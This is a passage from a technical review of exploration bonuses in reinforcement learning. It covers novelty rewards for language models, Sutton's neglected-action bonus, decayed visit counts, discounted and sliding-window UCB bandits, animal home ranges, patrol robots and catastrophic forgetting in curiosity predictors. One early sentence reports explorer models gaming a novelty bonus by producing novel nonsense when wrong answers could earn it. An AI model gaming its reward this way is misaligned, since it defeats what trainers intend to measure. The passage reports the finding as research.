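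*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) rewards novelty only in correct answers and caps the bonus at 20 percent of the highest ordinary reward. It measures novelty with a frozen copy of the model, so the standard for novelty doesn't change during training. This also means the bonus doesn't fade as the trained model becomes familiar with a method, so the cap has to keep it small.

*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* extends the idea of separate policies by training separate models. Its explorer models earn a novelty bonus for correct solutions, and the weight on that bonus falls from 0.75 to 0.25 over four rounds. When wrong answers could also earn the bonus, training became unstable because the explorers could raise their reward with novel nonsense. A filter keeps at most 500 solutions per round, all of them correct, complete and free of repetition loops. A student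 model learns from these solutions and then trains without any bonus.

Separating the student from the explorers protects abilities that the reward doesn't measure. A model trained on mathematics can forget much of its general knowledge and still earn a high task reward. Adding the novelty bonus directly to one model's reward made its solutions more varied but lowered its scores on tests of general knowledge. The student avoided this decline because it learned only from selected solutions produced by the explorers.

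*MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses counts to select training data rather than to add a bonus to an answer's reward. It ranks complete solutions by the average pseudo-count of their steps and trains the model on those with the lowest averages.

Rewarding novelty doesn't always help. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a bonus for finding sets of documents that no other attempt in the same training batch had found. The agent gained less than one trained only on correct answers, which solved five new problems and lost the ability to solve one. The comparison is uneven because a computer fault stopped the bonus run after 700 of 1,000 steps. But the original model already used 40 to 45 different search sequences per problem, so the bonus may have had little variety to add.

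### Is varied sampling curiosity?

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that most such methods don't make a model curious. Schmidhuber, who proposed the original prediction-error reward, is a co-author. By the paper's criteria, a curious agent must predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions during the current task, choose actions that it expects to improve them, and keep what it learns after the text it is working from is gone. If nobody has told it what to study, it must also choose its own questions.

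By this standard, the bonus of Dai and colleagues measures the wrong thing, because it depends on how low a probability the model gave its own answer, not on how well the model predicts anything outside itself. Amayuelas and colleagues contrast two agents investigating a new material. One generates many ideas and tests them in any order. The other, the only one they consider curious, works out what each idea predicts, runs the experiment that best distinguishes between the ideas, and uses the result to choose the next experiment.

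Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a language model can improve its predictions by learning from what it reads during a task. But they argue that this doesn't by itself make the model seek out informative actions, and that the improvement is lost once the text is no longer available to the model. Reinforcement learning changes the model permanently, but it usually takes place before the model is put to use.

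The argument is strongest for agents that run experiments or use unfamiliar software. It applies less well to a mathematics problem, where there is hardly any environment to predict. Zhang and colleagues point out that when a model adds a word, the result is fully predictable, because it is the same text with that word at the end. The uncertainty is about whether the solution will turn out to be correct, and a bonus for rare solutions can help resolve it.

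Amayuelas and colleagues also propose tests for curiosity that don't depend on the word itself. Given two actions of similar value for the task, a curious agent should prefer the more informative one, and this preference should disappear when its intrinsic reward is switched off. The scores reported for the mathematics bonuses can't show either effect, because they measure only how many problems a model solves.

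## Forgetting to keep up with a changing world

A novelty bonus that fades permanently suits a world that doesn't change. In a changing world, an agent's record of a place goes out of date no matter how often the agent has visited. *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it* (2026) studies an agent that must find food in a grid world every day, where barriers and food may move between days. A map could save the agent a lot of time if the world is fairly static. But the map mostly covers places the agent happened to explore, and some of it will be wrong by the time the agent uses it.

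Old observations should therefore count for less than new ones. Suppose that in each episode, every wrong door in the twenty-room maze has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting to lead somewhere new. Ten episodes after trying a door, the agent can be 99 percent sure that the door still leads back to room 1. After 1,000 episodes, it can be only 37 percent sure, even if it had already tried the door a hundred times.

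### A bonus for neglected actions

In 1990, Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, gave an agent a bonus for actions that it had not tried for a long time. The agent uses a design called Dyna. It stores what each action led to and, between real steps, practises on these stored results to improve its action values. If n is the number of steps since the agent last tried an action in a given state, the intrinsic reward for that action is

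r_intrinsic = √n

The agent adds this reward, multiplied by a bonus weight β, whenever it practises the action. Like Strehl and Littman's bonus, this also raises the values of actions that lead to a neglected one.

Sutton compared three agents in small mazes. Dyna-Q+ had the bonus, the second agent was the same but without it, and the third was an older version of Dyna that stores its policy separately from its values. All three took ten practice steps for every real one.

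In the blocking experiment, the agents learned a short path to the goal, then Sutton blocked it after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. On average over 50 runs, the agent with the bonus and the one without it both found the new path after about 800 steps. The older version hardly ever reached the goal again. In the shortcut experiment, the agents had 3,000 steps to learn a long path before Sutton opened a shorter one and left the long one open. Only the agent with the bonus found the shortcut.

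The bonus mattered more in the shortcut experiment because the agents had no other reason to look for the change. An agent following its usual route will run into a new barrier but not a new shortcut, and its values favour staying on that route as long as it works.

During the first 3,000 steps of this experiment, Dyna-Q+ learned the long path faster than the other agents but then collected reward at a slightly lower rate, because the bonus kept leading it off the path to check other actions. Sutton expected that if the maze never changed, Dyna-Q+ would eventually do worse than the agent without the bonus.

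### Why the price never goes away

The bonus β√n grows without limit as n increases. An action that is worse than the best one by an amount c therefore becomes attractive again once β√n exceeds c, after roughly (c/β)² steps. If c is ten times as large, the agent waits a hundred times as long, but no finite c makes it stop trying the action altogether. This is a problem when the action is catastrophic, such as driving off a cliff.

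In the twenty-room maze, one wrong door makes the agent miss the goal for that episode, so c is about 1. With β = 0.01, the agent would retry each wrong door about every 10,000 steps, or 500 episodes. If it retried each of the 60 wrong doors in a separate episode, it would miss 12 percent of its goals. With β = 0.001, it would miss only 0.12 percent, but a new shortcut could be open for 50,000 episodes before the agent tried it. Sutton suggested that a second learning process could adjust β to how variable the environment is.

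### Beliefs about barriers that move

The square root is a rule of thumb, since Sutton's agent has no model of how mazes change. Dayan and Sejnowski (1996), in *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, derived exploration bonuses from a statistical model of the agent's uncertainty. Computing the best balance between exploring and collecting reward is generally intractable, so they used an approximation and compared it with Dyna in mazes with moveable barriers. According to Ishii, Yoshida and Yoshimoto (2002), in *Control of exploitation–exploration meta-parameter in reinforcement learning*, the agent had a prior belief that a barrier was highly likely to disappear, which encouraged it to go back and check.

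A bonus based on such beliefs can level off where √n keeps growing. Suppose that in each episode a barrier has a 2 percent chance of disappearing if it is there and a 2 percent chance of returning if it isn't. After an agent bumps into the barrier, the probability that the way is open k episodes later is

½(1 − 0.96^k)

This is 2 percent after one episode, 17 percent after ten and 49 percent after a hundred, and it never exceeds 50 percent. After a hundred episodes, further waiting barely changes it. If barriers could disappear but never return, the agent's uncertainty would eventually fall, because the agent would become nearly certain that the barrier was gone.

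An agent with beliefs like these can decide that a place is never worth checking. Suppose a barrier is absent only 10 percent of the time in the long run and, when absent, has a 9 percent chance of returning in each episode. An opening then lasts about 11 episodes. If the shortcut behind it saves 10 moves per episode, finding it open saves about 111 moves, so a check saves about 11 moves on average, before subtracting the moves wasted on failed checks. If a failed check wastes 4 moves, the expected loss is 3.6 moves and checking is worthwhile. If it wastes 20 moves, the expected loss is 18, so the agent never checks, however long it waits, whereas Dyna-Q+ still would.

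Ishii and colleagues made the agent return to its prior belief by forgetting. Their agent estimates the probability of a barrier as

(mz + 1)/(m + 2)

where z is a recency-weighted share of the agent's attempts that met a barrier, and m is the effective number of attempts. Each new attempt adds 1 to m, and the end of each episode multiplies m by a number κ between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent has bumped into a barrier on every attempt, m is 8 and κ is 0.9. It starts with a 90 percent belief in the barrier. If it stays away, this falls to 79 percent after ten episodes and 57 percent after thirty, and it approaches 50 percent. Forgetting therefore has much the same effect as expecting barriers to move, without a model of how they move.

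### Forgetting values but not the map

Antonov and Dayan (2025), in *Exploring replay*, found that an agent can forget its action values and still miss a change in its environment if its map stays out of date. They simulated a maze with three corridors of different lengths, where a barrier blocked the exit from the middle one. After 2,000 moves, they removed the barrier and gave the agent another 2,000. The agent kept using the longest corridor, even though its action values faded throughout. Its map still contained the barrier, and practice on that map restored the values whenever they faded.

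In another version, the agent was uncertain whether the barrier was still there. Practice raised the value of going to look, starting at the barrier and working back toward the agent's position, and the agent went. When it found the barrier still in place, updating one action at a time left the values along the route somewhat too high, which could lead it to return. Updating whole sequences of actions together corrected this.

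Antonov and Dayan object that Sutton's bonus eventually raises the value of every neglected action, which leads to too much exploration, and that it ignores whether the agent could use what it might find. Their alternative needs far more computation. Their agent can plan how its beliefs will change only a few steps ahead, and it assumes that nothing changes after that. They also had to tell it where the barriers might be. Sutton's agent only needs to track the time since it last tried each action, so it can find a shortcut in a place that nobody specified in advance.

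### Counts that decay

Ishii and colleagues' effective number of attempts is a decayed count. An agent can keep one for visits to any state by updating it at every step:

N ← λN + visit

Here visit is 1 if the agent is in the state and 0 otherwise, and the forgetting factor λ is a number below 1. A visit made k steps ago contributes λ^k to the count. Even if the agent has been in the state at every step, the count can't exceed

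1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

The count bonus 1/√N therefore never falls below √(1 − λ).

| Forgetting factor λ | Highest possible count | Lowest possible bonus | Steps until a visit counts half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.316 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.100 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 6,931 |

With a decayed count and λ = 0.99, an agent receives a bonus of at least 0.1 on every step for as long as it runs. The bonus falls that low only if the agent never leaves one state. If it returns to a state every m steps, the bonus settles at √(1 − λ^m), which is 0.43 for m = 20 and 0.80 for m = 100. An agent that walks to the goal of the twenty-room maze in every episode would keep receiving 0.43 per room, whereas with an ordinary count its bonus would fall to 0.01 after 10,000 episodes.

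The agent keeps exploring because the bonus recovers in places it has left. The floor alone wouldn't cause this, because a bonus of 0.1 everywhere would give the agent no reason to go anywhere in particular. The recovery gives exploration a steady minimum rate when there is no task reward, but when there is one, the rate also depends on β. The goal of the maze is worth 0.05 per move, so with β = 0.001, even a full bonus of 1 on every move would add only a fiftieth of that, and the agent would keep walking to the goal. With a larger β, the bonus can keep pulling the agent off the best route, so a decayed count can make it perform worse in a maze that never changes.

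This bonus can't exceed 1 if N includes the current visit, because N is then at least 1 on arrival. If the agent instead uses the count from before the visit, N shrinks toward zero while the agent stays away, so the bonus has no upper limit. With λ = 0.99, the bonus then doubles every 138 steps and soon grows much faster than Sutton's square-root bonus.

Forgetting and change are sometimes hard to separate in animals. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* models mice that leave their nest to inspect an unfamiliar object. The exploration bonus shrinks while the mouse is at the object and recovers at a steady rate in the nest, "through forgetting or potential change". The mouse goes out when the bonus exceeds the expected harm from a possible attack. The model uses one recovery rate for both forgetting and change, and it treats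 the bonus as a simple substitute for fully calculating what the mouse could learn.

### Choosing among options whose payoffs shift

How fast an agent should forget depends on how often the world changes. The clearest results come from bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options with unknown average payoffs. The standard method is the upper confidence bound, or UCB, which adds a margin of error to each option's observed average, as interval estimation does. The agent's regret is the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option.

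If payoffs never change, regret under UCB grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays T. The agent achieves this by playing inferior options very rarely, so it can miss an improvement in one of them for a long time. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved that this trade-off is unavoidable. Under mild conditions, the regret in some problem where one option temporarily becomes the best is at least

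constant × T / (regret if nothing changes)

Ignoring constants, a method with a regret of about 9 over 10,000 plays without a change can have a regret of about 1,100 when there is a change. No method can keep its regret below about 100, the square root of the number of plays, in both cases.

Discounted UCB, which Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed in 2006, applies a forgetting factor to both the counts and the payoffs. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the agent picks the option i with the highest value of

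X̄(i) + 2√(ξ log n / N(i))

where N(i) is the decayed count of plays of option i, X̄(i) is the average payoff with the same weights, n is the sum of the decayed counts over all options, and ξ is a constant that sets the width of the margin. While the agent ignores an option, N(i) shrinks and its margin grows without limit, so the agent will eventually try it again. Garivier and Moulines introduced a sliding-window version, which gives full weight to the last τ plays and none to earlier ones. It uses ordinary counts within the window and a margin half as wide for the same counts, but it has to store the last τ choices and payoffs.

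They simulated 10,000 plays with three options that paid out 50, 30 and 40 percent of the time. Between plays 3,000 and 5,000, the third option paid out 90 percent of the time. Ordinary UCB detected the improvement quickly because it had played the third option so few times that its estimate of the average was still uncertain. But it took a very long time to return to the first option after the third went back to 40 percent. An average built on 2,000 plays at 90 percent drops to 50 percent only after 8,000 more plays at 40 percent. A decayed average with λ = 0.9975, the value in the simulation, drops that far in about 640 plays. Both forgetful methods adapted much faster overall and also kept up when one option's payoff rose and fell in a smooth cycle.

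### How fast to forget

For discounted UCB, Garivier and Moulines proved that the expected number of times the agent plays an option while it is not the best is at most

[a · T(1 − λ) + b · C/(1 − λ)] · log(1/(1 − λ))

where C is the number of changes, b approaches 1 as λ does, and a depends mainly on how far the option's payoff is below the best. The part with a is the cost of retesting inferior options, which rises as the agent forgets faster. The part with b is the cost of acting on old payoffs after a change, which rises as the agent forgets more slowly. To balance the two when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, they set

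λ = 1 − ¼√(C/T)

The regret then grows as √(CT) log T. A sliding window does slightly better, with √(CT log T).

The agent's memory, 1/(1 − λ), should therefore be much shorter than the time between changes. If the payoffs change every 10,000 plays on average, the formula gives a memory of 400 plays. If they change every 100 plays, it gives 40. The memory should shrink only tenfold when changes become a hundred times as frequent, because an agent with too short a memory can't tell which option is better. If changes continue at a constant rate, the bound on total regret grows in proportion to T, so the agent may never stop losing reward because of them.

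Retesting can use up many plays. Suppose two options have average rewards of 0.7 and 0.3 that never change. With λ = 0.9975 and ξ = ½, and ignoring chance variation, discounted UCB keeps playing the worse option about 9 percent of the time, indefinitely. If the gap is only 0.1, the share is about 31 percent.

Using the formula for λ also requires knowing the rate of change in advance, which an agent rarely does. And the payoffs can shift because the agent itself is learning. *Agent57* (2020), a successor to Never Give Up, uses a simplified sliding-window UCB to choose which of its policies to run in each episode. The Atari games stay the same, but each policy's score changes as it trains, so an old score is a poor guide to how well that policy would do now.

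An agent in a bandit problem can retest an option in one play, but an agent in a maze must first walk to the location it is retesting. This travel affects how large an area a forgetful agent keeps visiting.

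## How deliberate forgetting can limit an agent's range

The forum proposal to reward surprise in proportion to recall also included a way to limit exploration. In *ML and Deep Learning to automatically create AGI?*, Bitking expected curiosity to make an agent widen its search, and suggested that "programmed forgetting" could balance this and establish "some fixed territory". Fading records alone would not keep an agent within a territory, because an unvisited place is at least as novel as a half-forgotten one. The agent circling rooms 1 to 5 of the maze showed this.

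### Circling a set of fading places

A simple calculation, not taken from the thread, can illustrate when the idea works. Suppose an agent walks around a circuit of K places, one per step, and receives the count bonus 1/√N, where N is a decayed count with forgetting factor λ. Because the agent returns to each place every K steps, its bonus settles at √(1 − λ^K) per step.

A place it has never visited gives a bonus of 1. Let c be the extra cost of reaching such a place, compared with the next place on the circuit and in the same units as the bonus. Staying then pays at least as well as moving on when √(1 − λ^K) ≥ 1 − c, which means

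K ≥ ln(1 − (1 − c)²)/ln λ

With λ = 0.99 and c = 0.2, a new place gives a reward of 0.8, and so does each step around a circuit of about 102 places. With λ = 0.9, a circuit of about 10 places is enough to match that reward. The table lists the smallest circuit that can keep the agent from leaving for new places.

| Extra cost c | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.999 | No forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
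| 0 | None | None | None | None |
| 0.01 | 38 | 390 | 3,916 | None |
| 0.1 | 16 | 166 | 1,660 | None |
| 0.2 | 10 | 102 | 1,022 | None |
| 0.5 | 3 | 29 | 288 | None |

Without forgetting, the second lap gives a reward of only 1/√2, or 0.71, per step. That is less than 0.8, so the agent moves on after one lap, however large the circuit. A higher c only delays this. With c = 0.5, the agent would leave after four laps.

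With c = 0, new places always give more reward than repeating a circuit, because √(1 − λ^K) is below 1 for every K. A circuit of 1,000 places with λ = 0.99 gives only 0.00002 less, so an agent with imprecise value estimates might stay on it by accident. But its reward favours staying only if leaving carries a penalty large enough to outweigh that difference.

The agent can settle without planning whole laps. Suppose it looks only one step ahead and can move between known places without extra penalty. With λ = 0.99 and c = 0.2, it first turns back after 58 places, when a second visit to the first place yields 0.8. As visits add up, the highest bonus among known places sometimes drops below 0.8, and each time the agent adds a new place. It stops adding places at 102, because from then on at least one known place always yields 0.8 or more.

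The bonus weight β also affects the size of the territory when travel reduces task reward. If going to a new place reduces task reward by an extra 0.02 and β is 0.1, then c is 0.2. Halving β doubles c to 0.4 and shrinks the territory from 102 places to 45. Changing β made no difference to where an agent went when its only reward was the count bonus.

Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, proved a related result for the case where switching carries no penalty. They model a listener who tires of a song and enjoys it again after a break. Each option's reward falls in proportion to a decayed count of how often the listener has chosen it. If all the options are identical, the best plan is to cycle through all of them rather than a favourite few, so it never repeats one if there are more options than plays. The theorem doesn't cover the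 circuit exactly, because their reward falls linearly with the decayed count, while the count bonus falls as 1/√N.

In the same model, an agent that always takes the highest immediate reward will ignore an option whose initial reward is lower than what the others still give as the agent rotates among them. The cost c has the same effect on new places because it lowers their initial reward.

### When the agent pays only once

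The formula subtracts c for every new place. In open country, though, the next new place may be only one step beyond the last, so the agent takes the penalty only once, when it crosses the border. If it earns 0.8 per step at home and 1 per step outside, it makes up a one-off penalty of 10 in 50 steps. An agent that doesn't discount the future will therefore leave.

The problem recurs if the agent has to keep returning, for example to a charging station. It also recurs in the twenty-room maze, where every episode starts in room 1 and the agent must make its way out again.

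Discounting can keep an agent in familiar territory even when leaving means forgoing reward only once. Suppose the agent must take D unrewarded steps to reach the new region. Leaving is then worth γ^D times the present value of an endless supply of full bonuses, while staying on the circuit of 102 places is worth 0.8 times that value. With γ = 0.99, the agent leaves if the crossing takes 22 steps or fewer and stays if it takes longer.

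Forgetting stops that threshold from rising. After a million steps in 100 rooms, an agent with ordinary counts would stay only if the edge of its territory was more than 450 steps away, and that distance would keep growing as its bonus at home shrank. With a decayed count, a distance of 23 steps is enough to keep the agent there, however long it has already stayed.

### A map that drifts back toward ignorance

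In *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments* (1991), Thrun and Moller gave a simulated robot a form of programmed forgetting. The robot had a world model and a second network, the competence map, which estimated how large the model's error would be for any position and action. The robot explored by choosing actions with a high expected error.

The robot can measure its error only where it is. At every step, Thrun and Moller therefore trained the map on the error the robot had just made. They then trained it, with a small learning rate, on five random combinations of position and action as if the error there were the largest possible. Estimates for places the robot had left drifted slowly back toward maximum error, while new measurements kept the estimates low where it was active. Thrun and Moller reasoned that a model loses accuracy in neglected regions because the world changes and because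 training on other data disturbs what the network has learned.

The robot had to travel from a start to a goal in a room with a central obstacle and two equally good routes around it. A crash ended the run. A switching rule shifted the robot's priority between exploring and reaching the goal, and could turn exploration off when the robot predicted a collision. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions, with the model's final error shown as a share of its initial error.

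| Method | Runs | Crashes | Paths found | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 10,000 | 9,993 | 0 | 2.5% |
| Heading for the goal only | 15,000 | 11,000 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Competence map with switching | 15,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 0.4% |

The robot that headed only for the goal learned an accurate model along its one path and a poor one elsewhere. With the competence map, the robot used both paths about equally often. If it favoured one region for several runs, the estimates for other regions rose and eventually drew it away. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this upward drift, because Thrun and Moller report no version that has the map and switching but no drift.

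Forgetting did not confine this robot to a territory. Thrun and Moller concede that a robot using their method tries to explore more or less everything, which is feasible in one room but not in spaces too large to cover even once. They propose adding a test of "relevance" to stop exploration where it isn't worthwhile. Their robot corresponds to the zero-cost row of the table above. Neglected places all drift toward the same maximum wherever they are, so only the walls limit the robot's range. A test of relevance would serve the same purpose as c by making some unexplored places worth less than others.

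### Home ranges

Many animals keep to a home range, an area much smaller than they could cover. Simple models of random movement don't reproduce this, because the simulated animal's range grows without limit. In *Memory keeps you at home*, Van Moorter, Visscher and colleagues (2009) simulated an animal that tracked a changing food supply with a working memory and a reference memory. As it gained experience, it used food more efficiently and settled into a home range, which they judged by how much its ranges overlapped and how the area it covered grew over time. The home range appeared only when both memories acted together.

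Bracis, Gurarie and colleagues (2015), in *Memory Effects on Movement Behavior in Animal Foraging*, describe the mechanism as a balance between a memory that repels and one that attracts, which fade at different rates and weaken with distance. Their own model has the same two parts. After a visit, the pull of a place is

pull = L − ψS

where L is a slowly fading memory of good food, S is a quickly fading memory of having just eaten there, and ψ sets how much S counts. With the settings that worked best overall, ψ was 2, S faded at a rate of 0.01 per unit of time, and L faded a thousand times more slowly. If both start at full strength, the place repels the animal for about 69 units of time and attracts it after that.

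The repelling memory resembles a decayed visit count, since it drives the animal away from a place and then wears off. A novelty bonus has no counterpart to the attracting memory. A place with no memory attached has zero pull, so the animal is drawn more strongly to a good place it remembers, whereas an agent rewarded for novelty is drawn most strongly to places it hasn't visited.

Bracis and colleagues started their simulated animals with full knowledge of a small, bounded landscape, so they tested whether memory helps an animal eat, not whether it produces a home range. Animals with memory ate 0.43 on average, compared with 0.27 for animals that only slowed down where food was good and 0.18 for animals that moved at random. The best rate of forgetting depended on how fast food grew back. The best rate for S was 0.01 in four of six kinds of landscape when food regrew slowest, and 0.1 or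 0.5 in all six when it regrew ten times as fast. Animals also usually did better when they gave distant patches more weight, so a strong preference for nearby places can reduce how much an animal eats.

An agent can settle into a limited range without forgetting if the places in it recover. Berger-Tal and Avgar (2012), in *The Glass is Half-Full*, simulated foragers that remembered every patch perfectly and knew how fast its food regrew. A forager could stay in its patch, return to a known one or travel to a new one, and it chose whichever it expected to bring the most food over time. Unknown patches held 100 units of food on average, but the foragers' initial estimates ranged from 25 to 175.

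Even foragers that never revised their estimate stopped exploring once they found a set of patches at least as good as they expected. Only those with an estimate of 175 kept exploring, because no set of patches could match it. When foragers revised their estimates, all of them settled. Some optimism helped in the long run, because optimistic foragers looked longer and settled on better patches.

An agent with a novelty bonus resembles the forager with an estimate of 175, except that its high expectations are correct. Every new place provides the full bonus, so experience gives the agent no reason to lower its expectations. Learning alone therefore doesn't settle the agent the way it settles a forager that seeks food.

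Ranc, Cagnacci and Moorcroft (2022), in *Memory drives the formation of animal home ranges*, tested the role of memory in real animals by analysing the movements of 17 roe deer released into an Italian national park from which the species had disappeared. The deer had no earlier memories of the park. Their collars recorded a position every six hours, for 281 days on average. The researchers fitted one model in which only terrain and vegetation guided the deer, and another that added memory of past visits.

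Simulated deer with memory settled, much as most of the real deer did, while those without memory kept spreading out. The real deer revisited 34 percent of the locations they used, compared with 33 percent in simulations with memory and 3 percent in those without.

In this model, however, forgetting made the deer less likely to stay in familiar places. One visit made a location 28.5 times as attractive, but the memory faded with a half-life of 9.5 days, so after two months without another visit the location was only about 1.3 times as attractive as if the deer had never been there. A version in which deer also avoided places they had just left fitted the data better but changed the simulated ranges little. The study therefore provides good evidence that memory can create a territory, but little that forgetting does.

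According to *Patch-use dynamics by a large herbivore*, simulations of memory processes alone have failed to produce stable home ranges. The models that succeeded combined memory with food that varies from place to place.

The curious artificial agent in *Endogenous Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Curiosity* (2026) also has an attracting memory, which draws it back to regions where it did well. Older memories fade. Over 60 episodes, the training schedule shifted its emphasis from one region to a second and then a third. At the end, the first, second and third regions held 19, 29 and 38 percent of the memory. Forgetting moved the agent's focus to wherever the schedule had recently taken it. The schedule set the regions, so the result doesn't show that forgetting would have confined the agent to a fixed territory.

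### Patrol routes

Patrolling robots come closest to the circuit in the calculation. A designer gives them a map of places to watch, and the usual measure of success is idleness. *ε-Optimal Multi-Agent Patrol using Recurrent Strategy* (2025) defines this as the time since a robot last left a place. Designers try to keep the average or the maximum low. In *Graph Neural Network-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Distributed Coordination* (2024), a robot that reaches a place receives

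r = idleness of that place/average idleness of all places

with a tiny number added below the line to avoid division by zero. Like a decayed count, this makes a place more rewarding the longer the robot stays away, and the robot has a reason to keep moving for as long as it runs.

*Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (2025) points out that, for a single robot, finding the best patrol is the same problem as finding the shortest tour through every place on the map. Distance affects the order of visits, but the robot must still visit every place. A patrolling robot therefore has a fixed territory only because someone set the map's boundaries. If the map had no edge, there would always be places that no robot had reached, and their idleness would keep growing.

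### Robots whose habituation wears off

Habituation is the decline of a response when a stimulus repeats. Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro, in *A Real-Time Novelty Detector for a Mobile Robot*, built it into a novelty filter. One network sorts the robot's sonar scans into types, and each type has a connection whose strength measures how novel it is. The strength y follows

τ dy/dt = α(y₀ − y) − S

where y₀ is the starting strength, S is the stimulus, α controls recovery and τ sets the speed. While a type of scan keeps appearing, S is positive and y falls. When it stops appearing, S is zero and y climbs back toward y₀.

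The robot took a scan every 10 centimetres. With the chosen settings, a fully familiar scene became novel again after about 280 scans, or 28 metres of travel. By the same formula, the scene regained about two-thirds of its novelty while the robot made a single 10-metre run elsewhere.

Marsland and colleagues let the robot learn a corridor and then opened one of the doors. The open door was novel at first and became familiar over three runs. Between runs, they closed the door and tested the filter with learning switched off. The closed door, which the robot had known well, seemed more novel each time. When the robot trained in a different corridor, the features found only in the first corridor also came to seem more novel. Plain wall stayed familiar because the robot kept seeing it.

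The robot followed the walls regardless of the filter's output, so this experiment doesn't show where it would have gone if novelty had steered it. In *Novelty Detection for Robot Neotaxis*, Marsland and colleagues had a small robot turn toward whichever light was most novel. It turned to a steady light, then to a slowly flashing one, then to a fast one. When they switched off the steady light, the robot turned back toward the dark spot if its habituation could wear off and ignored it otherwise. In two other sequences of lights, it reacted the same way with or without forgetting. Recovery from habituation can therefore draw a robot's attention back to something old, though this robot only turned in place.

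In *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning*, Merrick (2010) used the same kind of habituation as the reward for a Lego robot that learned by reinforcement. The design adds no random actions, so any exploration has to come from the reward. Every new observation starts with high novelty, and the novelty of a neglected observation recovers toward its starting value without exceeding it. This recovery gives the robot a reason to return to old observations, but not to prefer them to new ones that are just as easy to reach.

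### The cost of relearning

Fading visit counts are enough to produce the circuit, so an agent could settle into it even with a perfect map. It would then spend time rechecking places it already knows. If forgetting also erases what the agent has learned there, it has to relearn the same things on every lap.

The calculation shows how little such an agent can know. At the smallest circuit that holds it, the bonus is 1 − c, so the decayed count of each place is

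N = 1/(1 − c)²

With c = 0.2, this is about 1.6, so the agent never has more than about 1.6 visits' worth of experience with any place, however many laps it completes. Suppose each visit gives one noisy reading, and the agent averages its readings with the same fading weights. The error of that average never falls below about 69 percent of a single reading's error. An agent that remembered everything would reduce it to 10 percent after 100 laps.

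Faster forgetting shrinks the agent's territory without helping the agent learn it better. The forgetting factor λ doesn't appear in the formula for N, so an agent circling 10 places with λ = 0.9 learns each one about as poorly as an agent circling 102 places with λ = 0.99. Only a higher penalty for leaving, c, raises the count, which reaches 4 with c = 0.5 and 100 with c = 0.9.

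## When forgetting misleads the explorer

A designer who multiplies visit counts by a forgetting factor decides how fast the agent forgets. Neural networks can also forget without being designed to, because training on new data can erase what they learned from older data (catastrophic forgetting). If the intrinsic reward is the network's prediction error, the agent can then receive a high reward for returning to a familiar place, as if it were new.

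### How a familiar room becomes new again

Suppose a predictor has two weights, w₁ and w₂, both starting at 0. In the kitchen it outputs w₁ + w₂, and the right answer is 1. In the hall it outputs w₁, and the right answer is −0.5. The intrinsic reward is the squared error, so the reward in the kitchen is initially 1.

Training in the kitchen raises both weights to 0.5, which brings the error there to zero. Training in the hall then lowers w₁ to −0.5. The output for the kitchen drops to 0 and the squared error there returns to 1, although nothing in the kitchen has changed.

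The predictor could predict both rooms correctly with weights of −0.5 and 1.5, and it approaches these weights if the agent keeps alternating between the rooms. The kitchen's error on each return is then 1, 0.25, 0.06 and so on. In a large network that learns in small steps, the amount of forgetting also depends on how long the agent trains elsewhere before it comes back.

An old place can become more rewarding than it was at first. If the right answer in the hall were −1.5, training there would raise the kitchen's squared error to 4. With a decayed count that includes the current visit, the reward can't rise above its first-visit value.

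### Paying for the same lesson again

A reward for learning progress may never run out if the error rises again between visits. Suppose a visit to a room lowers the agent's prediction error from 0.5 to 0.1, for a reward of 0.4. If the error stays at 0.1, later visits can add at most 0.1 in total. If it returns to 0.5 before every visit, the agent receives a reward of 0.4 each time. After 1,000 visits it has collected 400, and its model of the room is no better than after the first visit.

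Subtracting 0.4 for each relapse would restore the limit, but the relapse happens while the agent is elsewhere and not measuring the room's error. With β = 1, an agent that can return in fewer than eight steps gets more reward per step by relearning the room than by walking to the goal of the twenty-room maze, which yields 0.05 per step. The room traps the agent much as the coin did, even though everything in the room is predictable.

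The reward continues forever only if the predictor forgets the same amount each time. In the two-weight example, it forgets less each time, so the total reward from the kitchen is about 2.3 instead of 1. A predictor too small to fit both rooms would keep forgetting. Schillaci, Pico Villalpando and colleagues (2020) built a farming robot that chose goals by expected learning progress, and they gave it an episodic memory to counter catastrophic forgetting.

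### Curiosity that rises during training

*Never Forget* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2019) reported signs of the problem in the nine-room VizDoom maze where Pathak and colleagues had tested the intrinsic curiosity module. Agents with the module learned to reach the goal, but their performance dropped sharply after about 10 million steps. Yang and colleagues also removed the task reward and mapped the intrinsic reward, which rose again along paths the agent had already explored.

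To address the forgetting, Yang and colleagues based the reward on the error in predicting how the image moves between two frames. Agents with this reward kept their performance through 15 million steps. Yang and colleagues blame the forgetting on the difficulty of predicting the next frame. That can't be the whole explanation, because a version that predicted the next frame's raw pixels showed no drop in the easier of their two tasks, though it never learned the harder one.

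Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity*, studied the cause in a simpler setting. An agent moved at random on a 10-by-10 grid, where each cell showed its own fixed list of 32 random numbers. Every episode began in the middle, and the agent could not step back onto the starting cell. An RND predictor trained on each observation in turn for a million steps.

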